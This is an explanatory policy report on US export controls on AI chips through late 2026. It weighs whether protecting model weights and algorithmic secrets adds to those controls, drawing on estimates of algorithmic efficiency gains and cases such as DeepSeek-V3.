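# Securing AI model weights and algorithmic secrets alongside export controls on chips

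## What are export controls on chips meant to do, and what do they leave unprotected?

An export control requires a licence to send specified goods, software or technical knowledge to specified foreign recipients. Since October 2022 the United States has applied export controls to the chips that companies use to train and run advanced artificial intelligence, mainly to limit what reaches China. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide to the newest of these rules, describes the aim as limiting Chinese companies' access to the computing power they need for frontier models, which are models at or near the highest general capability of their time.

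Chips are only part of what a frontier model needs. The finished model is a computer file, and the methods behind it exist in code, documents and engineers' memories. All of these can cross borders without passing through customs. Some researchers and analysts therefore want AI companies and the US government to protect the files and methods as well as the hardware. Others doubt that this would work, or that the benefits would outweigh the drawbacks.

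### What goes into a model

In *The LLM Mirage*, Gupta and Reddie (2026) name three inputs that together determine how well a model performs: data, algorithms and compute. Data are the text, images or code the model learns from. Algorithms are the methods for turning that data into a working model. Compute is the arithmetic the chips perform, which engineers count in FLOP. One FLOP is a single operation, such as a multiplication.

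A language model is a large network of simple calculations whose settings, called weights, start as random numbers. During training, software feeds the network text, the network guesses the next word, and the software measures how wrong the guess was. The software then shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats this over trillions of words.

A weight is a number, such as 0.013, that sets how strongly one unit's output counts in the next unit's sum. Woodward and Rogoyski (2026) report in *Sovereign by necessity?* that Kimi K3, a model the Chinese company Moonshot AI released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion weights, also called parameters. At one byte per weight, that comes to 2.8 terabytes, which can fit on a hard drive for a home computer.

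The architecture specifies which of the network's calculations feed into which others. In a "mixture of experts" architecture, for example, the network contains many sub-networks and sends each word through only a few of them, which saves most of the arithmetic. The training algorithm is the procedure that adjusts the weights. The standard example is gradient descent, the loop of guessing and correcting. Hyperparameters are settings that people choose before or during training, such as the learning rate, which sets how far each correction moves the weights. Training becomes unstable if the learning rate is too high and wastes weeks of chip time if it is too low.

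A training run produces a model's weights. The architecture, training algorithm and hyperparameters are part of the recipe for that run, and people in this debate call the unpublished parts of the recipe algorithmic secrets. Someone who copies the weights can run and modify the finished model but may not know how to build its successor. Learning the recipe would provide that knowledge, but building the successor would still require chips and electricity.

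A better training method can substitute for chips. By a common rule of thumb, training a simple network takes about 6 × N × D FLOP, where N is the number of weights and D is the number of words or word fragments in the training text. For 100 billion weights and 10 trillion fragments, that is 6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. A thousand chips that each sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, a plausible working rate for Nvidia's H200 processor, would finish in a little under six months. If an engineer found a method that reached the same ability with half the operations, five hundred chips could finish in the same time. A country that cannot buy more chips would then gain as much from the method as from another five hundred chips.

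A model's weights are stored in the data centre where it was trained, with further copies in the data centres that answer users' requests. The code is in company repositories and on the laptops and cloud services that engineers use to work on it. The know-how, including knowledge of which plausible ideas failed, is spread across internal documents, chat threads and people's memories.

### Why Washington chose chips

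Compute is the only input to AI that is shipped as a physical product. The scholar Ben Buchanan, later a White House adviser on AI, called data, algorithms and compute the "AI triad". In an argument that Gupta and Reddie describe as influential, Buchanan held that compute gave the United States its most durable advantage, because the advanced chip industry is concentrated and a government can license what it ships. Buchanan thought data was "overvalued and overhyped" as a choke point.

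The H200 chip shows how narrow the supply chain is. Nvidia designs it, and the Taiwanese company TSMC, the world's largest contract chipmaker, manufactures it, according to AsiaOne's *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026). A regulator with power over a few such firms can restrict much of the world's supply. Officials can also set a numerical threshold for chips, license shipments against it and inspect data centres afterwards, but they have no comparable way to measure ideas.

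Research on scaling strengthened the case for controlling chips. Gupta and Reddie recount how teams at Baidu and then OpenAI found that performance improves predictably as models, datasets and compute grow, which made compute seem like a single measure of how advanced a model would be. President Biden's executive order on AI accordingly set its threshold for the largest models at 10²⁶ training operations. But the same research also showed what a chip threshold misses. Work on the Chinchilla models found that any fixed compute budget has a best split between the number of weights and the amount of training text. A lab that knows this split can train a better model on the same chips, and the finding can be stated in one sentence.

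### The rules from October 2022 to December 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security, the Commerce Department agency that issues export licences, released the first rule on 7 October 2022. It covered advanced chips, supercomputers and equipment for making semiconductors, and restricted chips based on their processing power and the speed of the links between them. *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023) revised the controls a year later. In December 2024, *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) expanded the controls on chipmaking and on goods that foreign firms produce with American technology.

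The broadest controls came in the last days of the Biden administration, when the Bureau's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025) set up a worldwide licensing system with easy access for trusted allies, quotas for most other countries and denial for adversaries. It also introduced the first control on the weights of certain closed models. In May 2025 the Trump administration announced it would not enforce the framework, and in December it said it would let approved Chinese customers buy the H200. Gupta and Reddie argue that the reversal happened because no one had defined the harm the controls were meant to prevent, so officials could renegotiate the thresholds whenever industrial priorities changed.

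The H200 decision became law on 15 January 2026. Until then, officials had reviewed such applications under a presumption of denial. Under the Bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), they now decide case by case if the chip is below two limits. Its "total processing performance", roughly its speed multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it handles, must be under 21,000, and its memory bandwidth must be under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The exporter must certify that the sale will not delay any American order, and may ship to China no more than half as much of the product as it ships to American customers. An independent laboratory in the United States must test the chips, and the buyer must screen anyone who uses them remotely.

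The House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Chairman Brian Mast Exercises Legislative Authority to Publicly Release AI Chip License* (2026) reports requests for 3.4 million chips under the new policy and approvals for more than 879,000, including some for Alibaba and Tencent, which the US Department of War designates as Chinese military companies.

Far fewer chips arrived, because Beijing restricted imports to make Chinese firms less dependent on American technology. James (2026) reported in *H200 AI GPUs finally reach China under case-by-case import licenses* that the first deliveries came only in August. According to AsiaOne, by November about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong waiting for Beijing's approval, while several big internet companies had obtained about 10,000 each. By then, Beijing was restricting the chips Washington had already approved more tightly than Washington was. Nvidia sold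 $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October, then stopped shipping them without explaining why.

A Chinese company could also rent American chips in a third country and train a model on them, even if it could not have bought those chips for use at home. The law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had held in opinions of 2009 and 2014 that renting out computing power was not an export. In guidance issued in May, BIS (2026) restated that chips destined for a Chinese-headquartered company need a licence even when the company operates elsewhere, but the guidance did not cover rental.

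The rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 closes much of that gap. According to the agency's announcement, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round the limits on shipments. An exporter now needs a licence if it knows the chips will go into a data centre that provides more than 12 million units of total processing performance to companies based in China or in other countries under a US arms embargo. That is about 570 chips at the January ceiling, a small cluster by the standards of frontier training. Morrison Foerster add that the rule extends licensing to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, with an exception for American-owned buyers, and formally repeals most of the 2025 framework, including its control on weights.

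Congress may tighten the rules again. One pending bill, the Chip Security Act, would make companies track advanced processors to prevent smuggling (The Korea Times, *China's access to Nvidia chips in doubt as curbs gain traction*, 2026). Another, the AI Overwatch Act, would bar sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, for at least 18 months (Faisal, *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China*, 2026). On 3 December Tim Scott, who chairs the Senate Banking Committee, backed adding chip measures to the annual defence bill (Political Wire, *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill*, 2026), but the bill had not become law by 5 December.

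### The case for guarding information too

Over four years, export rules have expanded from chip shipments to rented servers. The case for also protecting model weights and algorithmic secrets is that chip controls limit only one input to AI development, while a finished model or a better method can cross a border as information. A rival that copies the weights needs chips only to run the model, not to train it. A rival that learns a more efficient method gets more from every chip it has, including those it bought legally.

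Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in the June 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness* that a model is "just a large file of numbers on a server", and that whoever steals the file gets the model without paying to train it. Aschenbrenner supported the chip controls but thought protecting the secrets mattered more, guessing that the controls raised Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold, while keeping methods secret could be worth ten to a hundred times the compute.

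Aschenbrenner argues that training methods needed protection immediately, because the labs were already developing the techniques that later systems would use and had only recently stopped publishing them. Stealing the weights of GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model, would in his view have done China little good without those methods. Weight theft would become dangerous later, once a model could automate AI research, but work on protecting weights still had to start early because it requires new hardware and redesigned data centres. The essay gives an insider's impressions of how badly the labs kept their methods secret (talk at San Francisco parties, thousands of staff with access, hardly any background checks) but no measurements.

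Aschenbrenner's essay cites a security expert who estimated that China could probably still steal the weights if it made this its first priority, even after an all-out private effort to stop it. Aschenbrenner therefore proposes bringing in the government, which can vet employees and prosecute leaks. He recommends a report by RAND, an American policy research institute, as the best account of what protecting weights would take.

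The usual objection to strict security is that it slows research. Aschenbrenner replies that American labs would do better to advance at 90 per cent of their speed and keep the results than to advance at full speed and have everything stolen. That is right if the choice is between perfect secrecy and total leakage. But labs gain much less from giving up 10 per cent of their speed if security stops only some of the theft, or if Chinese researchers would soon have found the same methods themselves.

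Other critics question how much there is to protect. Gupta and Reddie write that Chinese firms used common techniques to train strong models, including DeepSeek-R1, on chips that complied with the export rules. This weakens the case for relying on chip controls alone, but it also weakens the case for secrecy, because techniques that are already common can't be kept secret. They also point to military systems that don't need frontier models. Ukrainian forces use models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models, on hardware roughly 14 times less powerful than an H200. Protecting the leading labs' secrets would not restrict weapons of that kind.

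Kimi K3 raises a similar difficulty because it is an open-weight model, meaning anyone may download its weights. American secrecy can protect the lead that the best closed models have over such models. Woodward and Rogoyski report that the British and American governments' AI testing institutes measured this lead in July 2026, using 41 recent flaws in V8, a widely used piece of browser software. The most capable closed models achieved the most severe kind of break-in, running code of the attacker's choice, on an average of 20 of the 41 flaws, while Kimi K3 achieved it on none. The gap was smaller on a simulated corporate network where a full intrusion took 32 steps. Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the leading American models reached step 28.5. The testers had switched off the closed models' system-level safeguards, so the figures overstate what an ordinary customer could do with those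 models. They better indicate what a thief would gain, since anyone who holds the weights can run the model without those safeguards.

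## How fast does algorithmic progress weaken controls on hardware?

Chip controls limit how many operations a rival can perform, but engineers keep finding ways to get more capability from each operation. A cluster too small to train a certain model in 2023 may therefore be large enough in 2026. How long a hardware control remains effective depends on how fast methods improve, and estimates of that speed vary widely.

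### Effective compute

Researchers put chips and algorithms on one scale using effective compute, which is physical compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency relative to a base year. If a lab needed 10²⁵ FLOP to train a certain model in 2024 and needs only a quarter of that for an equally good one in 2026, its algorithms are now four times as efficient. A training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in 2026 therefore counts as 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP of effective compute in 2024 terms.

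If training efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, an ability that takes C operations to train today will take C / gᵗ operations after t years. Much of the argument about hardware controls depends on the size of g.

### The record from 2012 to 2023

Nobody can observe efficiency directly, so researchers infer it from the performance of past models. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*, gathered results for about 231 models on standard collections of text. Each result gives the model's loss, a measure of how badly it predicts the next word. They started from the scaling law in the Chinchilla work, which relates the loss L to the number of weights N and the amount of training text D:

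L = E + A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ

Here E is the error that remains however large the model gets. The other two terms shrink as the model and its training text grow. The researchers let N and D count for more each year, as if a model of fixed size were gaining weights, and looked for the growth rates that best fit the record. Because training takes about 6 × N × D operations, the growth rates of N and D add up to the growth rate of effective compute.

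By this method, the compute needed to reach a fixed loss halved about every 8.4 months, a 2.7-fold reduction each year. The 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 4.5 to 14.3 months, or from 6.3-fold to 1.8-fold a year. Even the slowest rate in that interval is faster than Moore's law, under which hardware performance doubles about every two years, or grows 1.4-fold a year.

Between 2014 and 2023, bigger training runs improved models more than better algorithms did. Extrapolating the trend, Ho and colleagues estimate that algorithms improved models as much as a 22,000-fold increase in compute would have, while physical compute grew about a million-fold. This supports targeting chips with controls, at least for those years. The 22,000 estimate is shaky, though, because no pair of models in the data shows a gain anywhere near that large, and the method cannot separate better algorithms from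 better training text.

A smooth yearly rate may also hide a few large jumps. *Algorithmic progress in language models* credits the transformer, the architecture behind almost all current language models, with a compute-equivalent gain of about seven, meaning that a lab using older architectures would have needed about seven times the compute to match it. That is about a fifth of all algorithmic progress over nine years, on a logarithmic scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) attributes a far larger share, 72 per cent of the gains at 2023 levels of compute, to replacing LSTMs, an older design that reads text one word at a time, with transformers. It attributes most of the rest to the Chinchilla finding about how to divide a compute budget. If that is right, a one-year lead in methods could be worth very little in most years, but a great deal when it includes an advance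 as large as the transformer.

### Newer estimates

The 2012–2023 figures cover only pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Labs now follow it with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that pretraining loss does not measure what this second stage adds. For example, Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's* (2026) reports that Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining loss but scored 130, 133 and 140 on Anthropic's internal index of capabilities.

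A newer estimate uses test scores instead of loss, so it captures gains from both stages. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) combines 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 tests into a single scale of capability. To isolate the effect of compute, it uses three generations of Meta's LLaMA models, because models within each generation share a training recipe but differ in compute. Capability rose by 0.168 units for each one-unit increase in the natural logarithm of compute. Among the most capable models of each period, capability also rose by 0.297 units a year beyond what extra compute could explain. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297/0.168), or about sixfold.

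The sixfold estimate is very uncertain. The first two LLaMA generations give fivefold and fourfold, the third gives twentyfold, and the full range runs from no gain to fiftyfold. The researchers are suspicious of the third generation's figure but found no strong reason to drop it. They also assume that a new method saves the same proportion of compute at every scale, which is doubtful because some advances help mainly in very large training runs.

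Companies have better data on algorithmic progress than outsiders but publish little of it. According to Radar Digital, Kaplan disclosed in December 2026 that Anthropic had trained most of that year's Claude models, including some that set performance records, with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, and attributed this to rapid algorithmic progress. The disclosure shows that frontier training needs less compute than many outsiders had supposed, but it does not give a yearly rate of progress. Calculating that rate would require knowing how much compute the previous year's methods would have needed for the same result.

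Davidson (2026) guesses in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* that labs make this comparison internally. In Davidson's hypothetical example, a lab trains its 2026 model with 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP and calculates that its 2025 methods would have needed 10²⁶ FLOP to match it, a gain of about threefold. Davidson suspects that rumours of tenfold yearly gains come from calculations like this.

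There are signs that progress sped up in 2026, but they are hard to interpret. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November, gives pretraining results for OpenAI's models going back to GPT-3.5. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the research organisation METR, calculates that the loss had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than in the preceding years. But that trend reflects added chips as well as better methods. *gw's Shortform* (gw, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, so two years of research and a backlog of unused computing power took effect together. That seems at least as likely as a sevenfold jump in the pace of discovery, particularly since the models' measured capabilities did not accelerate to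 match.

The price of using AI models is falling faster than any central estimate of the fall in compute needed to train them. The research group Epoch AI estimated in September 2026 that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score was dropping about 13-fold a year. *The Price of Progress* (2025) collects earlier estimates, which range from about threefold to a thousandfold a year depending on the test and the level of performance. These prices fall because chips get cheaper, models get smaller, the software for running them improves and profit margins shrink. A 13-fold fall in price therefore does not mean that a rival needs 13 times fewer chips to train a model. For the fall in training compute, threefold to sixfold a year is a sensible working range, though both ends are uncertain.

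### What this does to a fixed limit

If algorithmic efficiency grows by a factor of g each year, the compute needed for a given ability falls to a tenth in log 10 / log g years. An ability that needs 10²⁶ FLOP today would need 10²⁵ FLOP in about 2.1 years if efficiency grows threefold a year, or about 1.3 years if it grows sixfold.

The same calculation gives the delay that a chip shortage causes. A country with a tenth of the leader's compute and equally good methods will reach any given ability 2.1 years after the leader at the slower rate, or 1.3 years after at the faster one, even if it never gets another chip. Aschenbrenner guessed that export controls raise Chinese labs' computing costs perhaps threefold. That would mean a delay of one year at the slower rate and about seven months at the faster one.

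A limit set in units of hardware therefore loosens by itself. The November 2026 rule on remote access requires a licence for data centres that provide Chinese companies with more than about 570 H200-class chips. If algorithmic efficiency grows threefold a year, 570 chips will do the work of about 5,100 within two years. To keep the same abilities out of reach, the Bureau of Industry and Security would have to lower the limit to about 63 chips. If efficiency grows sixfold a year, the limit would have to be 16 chips, which fit in two ordinary AI servers. Officials have some hope of tracking clusters of several hundred chips, but very little hope of tracking every pair of servers rented out in Malaysia or Brazil.

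Compute thresholds for regulating models go out of date in the same way. Most of Anthropic's 2026 models would have fallen below the threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs in President Biden's executive order. In IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish warns that a 10²⁶ threshold on its own could miss capable models. Since June the company has recommended 10²⁵ for large developers. McCandlish still regards compute as an essential input, but wants regulators also to consider what a model can do and how much AI is speeding up research. A tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about two years of progress at threefold a year, after which regulators have to cut it again.

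The disclosure also bears on whether governments can let labs publish their methods if they monitor chips closely enough. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), another LessWrong post, describes a proposal called Plan A, under which labs could safely publish their algorithms because inspectors would monitor every cluster large enough to exploit them. If frontier models need less than 10²⁶ FLOP, many more clusters are large enough, and inspectors will miss some of them.

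Vladimir Nesov replied in the same thread that Anthropic had said "most" models, so the strongest ones may well have used more compute. Nesov guesses 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP for Claude Fable 5, one of Anthropic's strongest models of 2026. If newer methods cut the compute needed to a third, matching it would still take 10²⁶ FLOP. The figures are guesses, but the reply is fair, because a threshold should be judged against the compute used to train the most dangerous models, which Anthropic has not published.

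### Who gains from better methods

Better methods let a rival do more with its chips, which seems to weaken chip controls, but they do the same for everyone else. *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) separates two effects, adapting an idea that *Social and Governance Implications of Improved Data Efficiency* (Tucker and colleagues, 2020) had applied to training data. The access effect is that a given level of performance gets cheaper, so more people can reach it. Training a program to classify a standard set of images with 93 per cent accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 by 2021. The performance effect is that any given budget, including the largest, buys a better model than before.

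If two labs use the same methods, but one can use 10²⁶ FLOP on a training run and the other 10²⁵, threefold annual progress lets the smaller lab build after 2.1 years what the larger one could build at the start. By then the larger lab can do with 10²⁶ FLOP what would have taken 10²⁷ at the start, and it has capabilities that nobody had before. The ratio between them stays at ten as long as both draw on the same pool of methods. Pilz and colleagues conclude that whoever invests most in compute will generally discover new capabilities first, including dangerous ones, and everyone else will get them later.

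Whether this keeps chip controls effective depends on their aim. A tenfold advantage in chips keeps its value for staying ahead of China however fast methods improve. But if the aim is to stop China from ever having a particular ability, such as designing a biological weapon, the controls can only delay it, and faster progress shortens the delay. Being ahead may help during that time, for instance if the leader's models find and fix software flaws before weaker models can exploit them. Pilz and colleagues doubt that this works everywhere, noting that in biology even a superior model may not find a cure for a toxic agent that a somewhat weaker one designed.

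A lead in compute also loses value where performance has a ceiling. Programs for reading handwritten digits passed 99 per cent accuracy in the early 2000s, and a lab with a thousand times the compute could hardly do better. Where a military or commercial task has such a ceiling, the leader reaches it first and the others then catch up. In direct competition, however, even a small advantage can be valuable, because a slightly better trading program can take most of the profit.

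Open-weight models can also widen access, because others can use them without paying for a large training run. Epoch AI's *top 10 data insights and gradient updates of 2025* reports that the best open-weight models able to run on a consumer graphics card trailed the frontier by a year or less.

### Why chip controls and secrecy multiply

Pilz and colleagues first assume that everyone shares the same methods, then drop the assumption. Leading labs have become reluctant to publish. OpenAI described GPT-2's architecture, data and algorithms in 2019 but released almost none of this information for GPT-4 in 2023. Unpublished methods add to the leader's advantage in chips, and they spread only when they leak, when staff change employers or when rivals discover them independently.

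Effective compute is the amount of hardware multiplied by the efficiency of the methods run on it, so a lead in chips multiplies a lead in methods. Suppose one country has ten times as many chips as another and methods a year ahead, with efficiency growing threefold a year. Its lead in effective compute is thirtyfold (10 × 3). If the second country steals the methods, the lead drops to tenfold, and the second country gains as much effective compute as it would by tripling its stock of chips. If the first country instead keeps its methods secret but relaxes its chip controls until the two have equal hardware, its lead falls to threefold.

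Faster algorithmic progress makes a fixed chip limit outdated sooner, but it is also the best reason to guard the methods, because it makes a lead in them more valuable. At sixfold progress a year, the same one-year lead in methods turns a tenfold chip advantage into a sixtyfold one. Theft of the methods would erase five-sixths of that total, leaving only the tenfold advantage from chips.

Capability rises with the logarithm of compute, so a sixtyfold lead in effective compute does not make models sixty times as good. In the *Rosetta Stone* estimates, that lead is worth about 0.69 units of capability. The frontier advances by about 0.55 units a year, so the lead is about fifteen months. The theft shortens it to between eight and nine months. Preventing the theft in this example would therefore preserve roughly six or seven months of lead, an estimate subject to the same wide error as the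 LLaMA figures.

The multiplication also treats each country as a single lab. American chips belong to several companies that keep secrets from one another, and no one company can use all the chips in a training run. A Chinese lab that stole the best methods from each American company could have better methods than any one of them. When the leader finds something new, though, the gap in methods opens again unless the thief still has access.

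## Can a rival short of chips find or use the same advances?

Some methods help mainly in large training runs, so a rival short of chips may be unable to discover or use them. The calculations so far leave this out, because they apply the same percentage saving in compute to every cluster.

### Methods that pay off only at scale

Foley, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-e Guess*, sort advances in language models into two classes. A compute-independent advance gives similar gains over its predecessor on small and large training runs. A compute-dependent advance gives little on small runs, or even makes the model worse, but gives large gains on big ones. The team, from the University of Chicago, measures each advance by its compute-equivalent gain:

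CEG = C_b / C_e

C_b is the compute a model needs with the old method, and C_e is the compute an equally good model needs with the new one. The team estimates compute by multiplying the number of weights in use at each training step by the number of steps.

The estimates for the transformer are based on figures from the 2017 paper that introduced it. One of the best earlier systems for translating English into German took 7.7 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to train, and a small transformer did at least as well with 3.3 × 10¹⁸, a 23-fold gain. For English into French, a larger transformer used 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP to match a group of older models that had taken 1.2 × 10²¹, a 52-fold gain. The other estimates also come from published results.

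| Advance | What it does | Estimated gain | Class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transformer | Compares all the words in a passage at once instead of reading them in order | 20 to 50 | Compute-dependent |
| Mixture of experts | Sends each word through a few of many sub-networks | 7 to 11 | Compute-dependent |
| Sparse attention | Compares each word with only some of the earlier ones | 4.8 | Compute-dependent |
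| FlashAttention | Makes the same comparisons with less traffic to the chip's slower memory | 2 to 4 | Compute-independent |
| Rotary embeddings | Encode word order by rotating the numbers that represent each word | 1.7 | Compute-independent |
| Layer normalisation | Rescales the numbers inside the network to keep training steady | 1.7 | Compute-independent |

The largest gains are all compute-dependent, which supports the case for chip controls, but the estimates are rough. The figure for rotary embeddings comes from comparing a model of 110 million weights with one of 65 million that performed about as well after the same number of steps, and attributing the whole difference to the embeddings. The upper figure for mixture of experts comes from comparing two models that also differed in many other ways.

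The team tested the classification by training scaled-down versions of GPT-2 with a public program called nanoGPT. Layer normalisation, rotary embeddings and FlashAttention together gave a gain of 3.48 in a model of about 50 million weights and 1.80 in one of about 110 million. A lab can evidently improve its models without a large cluster. But the gain nearly halved when the model roughly doubled in size, which fits poorly with the label "compute-independent". Two sizes are too few to establish a trend, and the team did not always train the models to completion. The runs provide very little evidence of how the same methods behave in models with a trillion weights.

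The experiments provide even less evidence for the compute-dependent class. The models were too small for a mixture of experts, and the first version of the paper properly tested only one compute-dependent method, multi-query attention, which lets parts of the network share stored data. It made the model slightly worse, with a gain of 0.91. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, an essay about the results, correctly objected that multi-query attention is meant to make a finished model run faster, which the experiment did not measure. The revised paper added sparse attention and the second model size, but the evidence that transformers and mixtures of experts need scale still comes from other research.

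*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* gives better evidence for the transformer. Researchers at MIT trained transformers and LSTMs, an older design, at a range of sizes up to 29 million weights. Both improved with more compute, but the transformers improved faster, so the gap widened. The LSTMs needed about 8 times as much compute as the transformers to reach a modest level of performance and 29 times as much to reach a better one. By extrapolation, the researchers estimated that switching to transformers gave a 352-fold gain in compute efficiency for a typical large training run of 2023, about 1.3 × 10²² FLOP. Later refinements such as rotary embeddings gave roughly the same gain at every size tested, and their combined gain was less than tenfold.

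For a lab limited to 10¹⁶ FLOP, the same calculations give a gain of perhaps 20-fold from a decade of algorithmic progress, less than the 32-fold that Moore's law alone would have given. The yearly efficiency gains in the literature, which range from 3-fold to 60-fold according to *The Closing Window* (2026), may therefore describe the gains of labs with fast-growing budgets. A lab with a small, fixed cluster would have gained much less.

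The 352-fold figure comes from extrapolating a curve from tiny models across several orders of magnitude, so a small error in its slope would change the figure a lot. But when the researchers varied the difference in slopes by 25 per cent either way, the transformer and the Chinchilla finding still accounted for most of the progress. The study may also understate how much of the progress depends on scale. It counts mixture of experts as a constant twofold gain. *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, cites two later studies in which the gain grows with compute. One estimates a 7-fold gain at 10²² FLOP, and the other a 20-fold gain at only 10²⁰ FLOP. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning also works badly below a certain scale, but found no conclusive evidence.

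A comparison of finished models suggests that secrets help most below the frontier, where a rival short of chips has to work. *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?* (Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson, 2026) analyses 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025, using their training compute and their scores on a broad test of knowledge and reasoning. Compute explains 80 to 90 per cent of the performance of the best models. Company-specific methods matter more among smaller models, where some developers are up to 61 times as efficient as others.

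But "secret sauce" includes good data and the use of stronger models as teachers, so algorithms account for only part of the advantage. The analysis also uses the same efficiency multiplier for all of a company's models, whatever their size. If a method's benefit grows with compute, the calculation will count some of that benefit as an effect of compute. A lab with old methods and plenty of chips might therefore have done much worse than the 80 to 90 per cent figure implies.

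### Discovering methods with few chips

A rival that cannot steal a method may still discover it. *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (Barnett, 2025) lists 36 pretraining innovations used in two open-weight models, Meta's Llama 3 and the Chinese company DeepSeek's DeepSeek-V3. Barnett estimated the compute used in the experiments reported in each innovation's original paper. The transformer experiments took an estimated 4 × 10¹⁹ FLOP on a machine with eight chips. Eight Nvidia H100 chips, each sustaining 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second, could repeat them in three and a half hours.

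Barnett calculates that a cap of eight H100s would have ruled out only about half of the innovations, as would a cap on operations at about the total used to train GPT-2. A quarter of the innovations took almost no computation because they were faster ways of doing the same mathematical work, though testing some of them still took hundreds of chips. Barnett concludes that American export controls are unlikely to slow the discovery of new methods in rival states.

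The figure of one half probably overstates what a small lab could do. Barnett found hardware figures for only 23 of the 36 innovations, and the other 13 include some of the most compute-intensive. The experiments behind the Chinchilla finding took about 10²³ FLOP, which would occupy eight H100s for a year. The totals also leave out failed experiments, most of the later work needed to confirm that a method still helps in a large model, and anything closed labs have kept secret. However, researchers with few chips would waste less compute and look for methods that suit small clusters.

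Innovations are also taking more compute to develop. Among those that used a significant amount, the total compute used rose about 2.5-fold a year. If this continues to 2028, the median innovation will take 10²⁴ FLOP, and the median hardware used will be equivalent to about 1,000 H100s. A limit at that level would stop most university groups but not China's big internet companies, several of which have about 10,000 H200s each.

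Researchers disagree about how much a shortage of chips hampers discovery. *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (Josephson, 2025) argues that labs needed large amounts of compute to develop and validate the biggest advances. A LessWrong commenter replied that transformers, mixtures of experts and multi-query attention all began with experiments of around 10¹⁹ FLOP, roughly a ten-millionth of a frontier training run. In the commenter's view, a small experiment with an unimpressive gain is enough if it can predict a large one. Another commenter pointed out that OpenAI had predicted GPT-4's performance from runs a thousandth of the size.

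Barnett's figures support the commenter's point about the transformer. They also show that developing an old idea into its modern form can take a lot of compute. DeepSeek's version of mixture of experts took 1.2 × 10²³ FLOP, about 3,000 times as much as the original transformer experiments. Josephson adds that "small" experiments at leading labs now use dozens or hundreds of H100s, far more than most independent researchers can get.

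Even the commenter expects a shortage of chips to slow research. The commenter guesses that a lab with a fifth of the compute and the same human researchers would make algorithmic progress about half as fast, and that progress would be about 3.5 times slower if AI systems did all the research, because the lab would have fewer AI researchers as well as fewer experiments. Foley and colleagues point out that a lab with many chips can also test more small ideas at once, so it may lead in compute-independent methods too.

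### The case of DeepSeek-V3

DeepSeek released DeepSeek-V3 in December 2024 and reported that training took 2.788 million hours on H800 chips, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips that Nvidia made for the Chinese market. Two thousand chips could finish that training in about two months. Meta had used 30.84 million hours on H100s to train the largest Llama 3.1 model, which performed about as well as DeepSeek-V3 or slightly worse. Foley and colleagues base their upper estimate for mixture of experts on this elevenfold difference, but DeepSeek also used a more compact form of attention and lower-precision arithmetic.

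The 2.788 million hours cover the final training run and exclude earlier research. By Barnett's estimates, the experiments behind the five listed innovations that DeepSeek developed itself used about 5.4 × 10²³ FLOP in total, or some 370,000 chip-hours at 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second. Including them adds 13 per cent to the reported figure, and the true addition must be larger because Barnett could count only published experiments. Training hours also do not show whether DeepSeek trained on the outputs of other companies' models.

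According to Josephson, DeepSeek's most effective methods were compute-dependent, so the company must have had enough chips to benefit from them. It still wanted more chips; its chief executive said that money had never been the obstacle and that "bans on shipments of advanced chips are the problem." DeepSeek-V3 shows that a company with restricted chips can get close to the frontier, but it doesn't rule out that the restrictions held DeepSeek back, because nobody knows what the company would have built with ten times the hardware.

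Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, released a month earlier, is a similar case. In *Whack-a-Chip*, Gupta, Walker and Reddie (2024) used the project's public files to find that Tencent had trained the model on Nvidia's H20, a weaker chip that export rules allowed at the time. To make the most of these chips, Tencent used a mixture of experts, a compact number format from Google, and Microsoft's DeepSpeed software, which spreads a model across many processors. All three were already public, so better security at American labs would not have kept them from Tencent.

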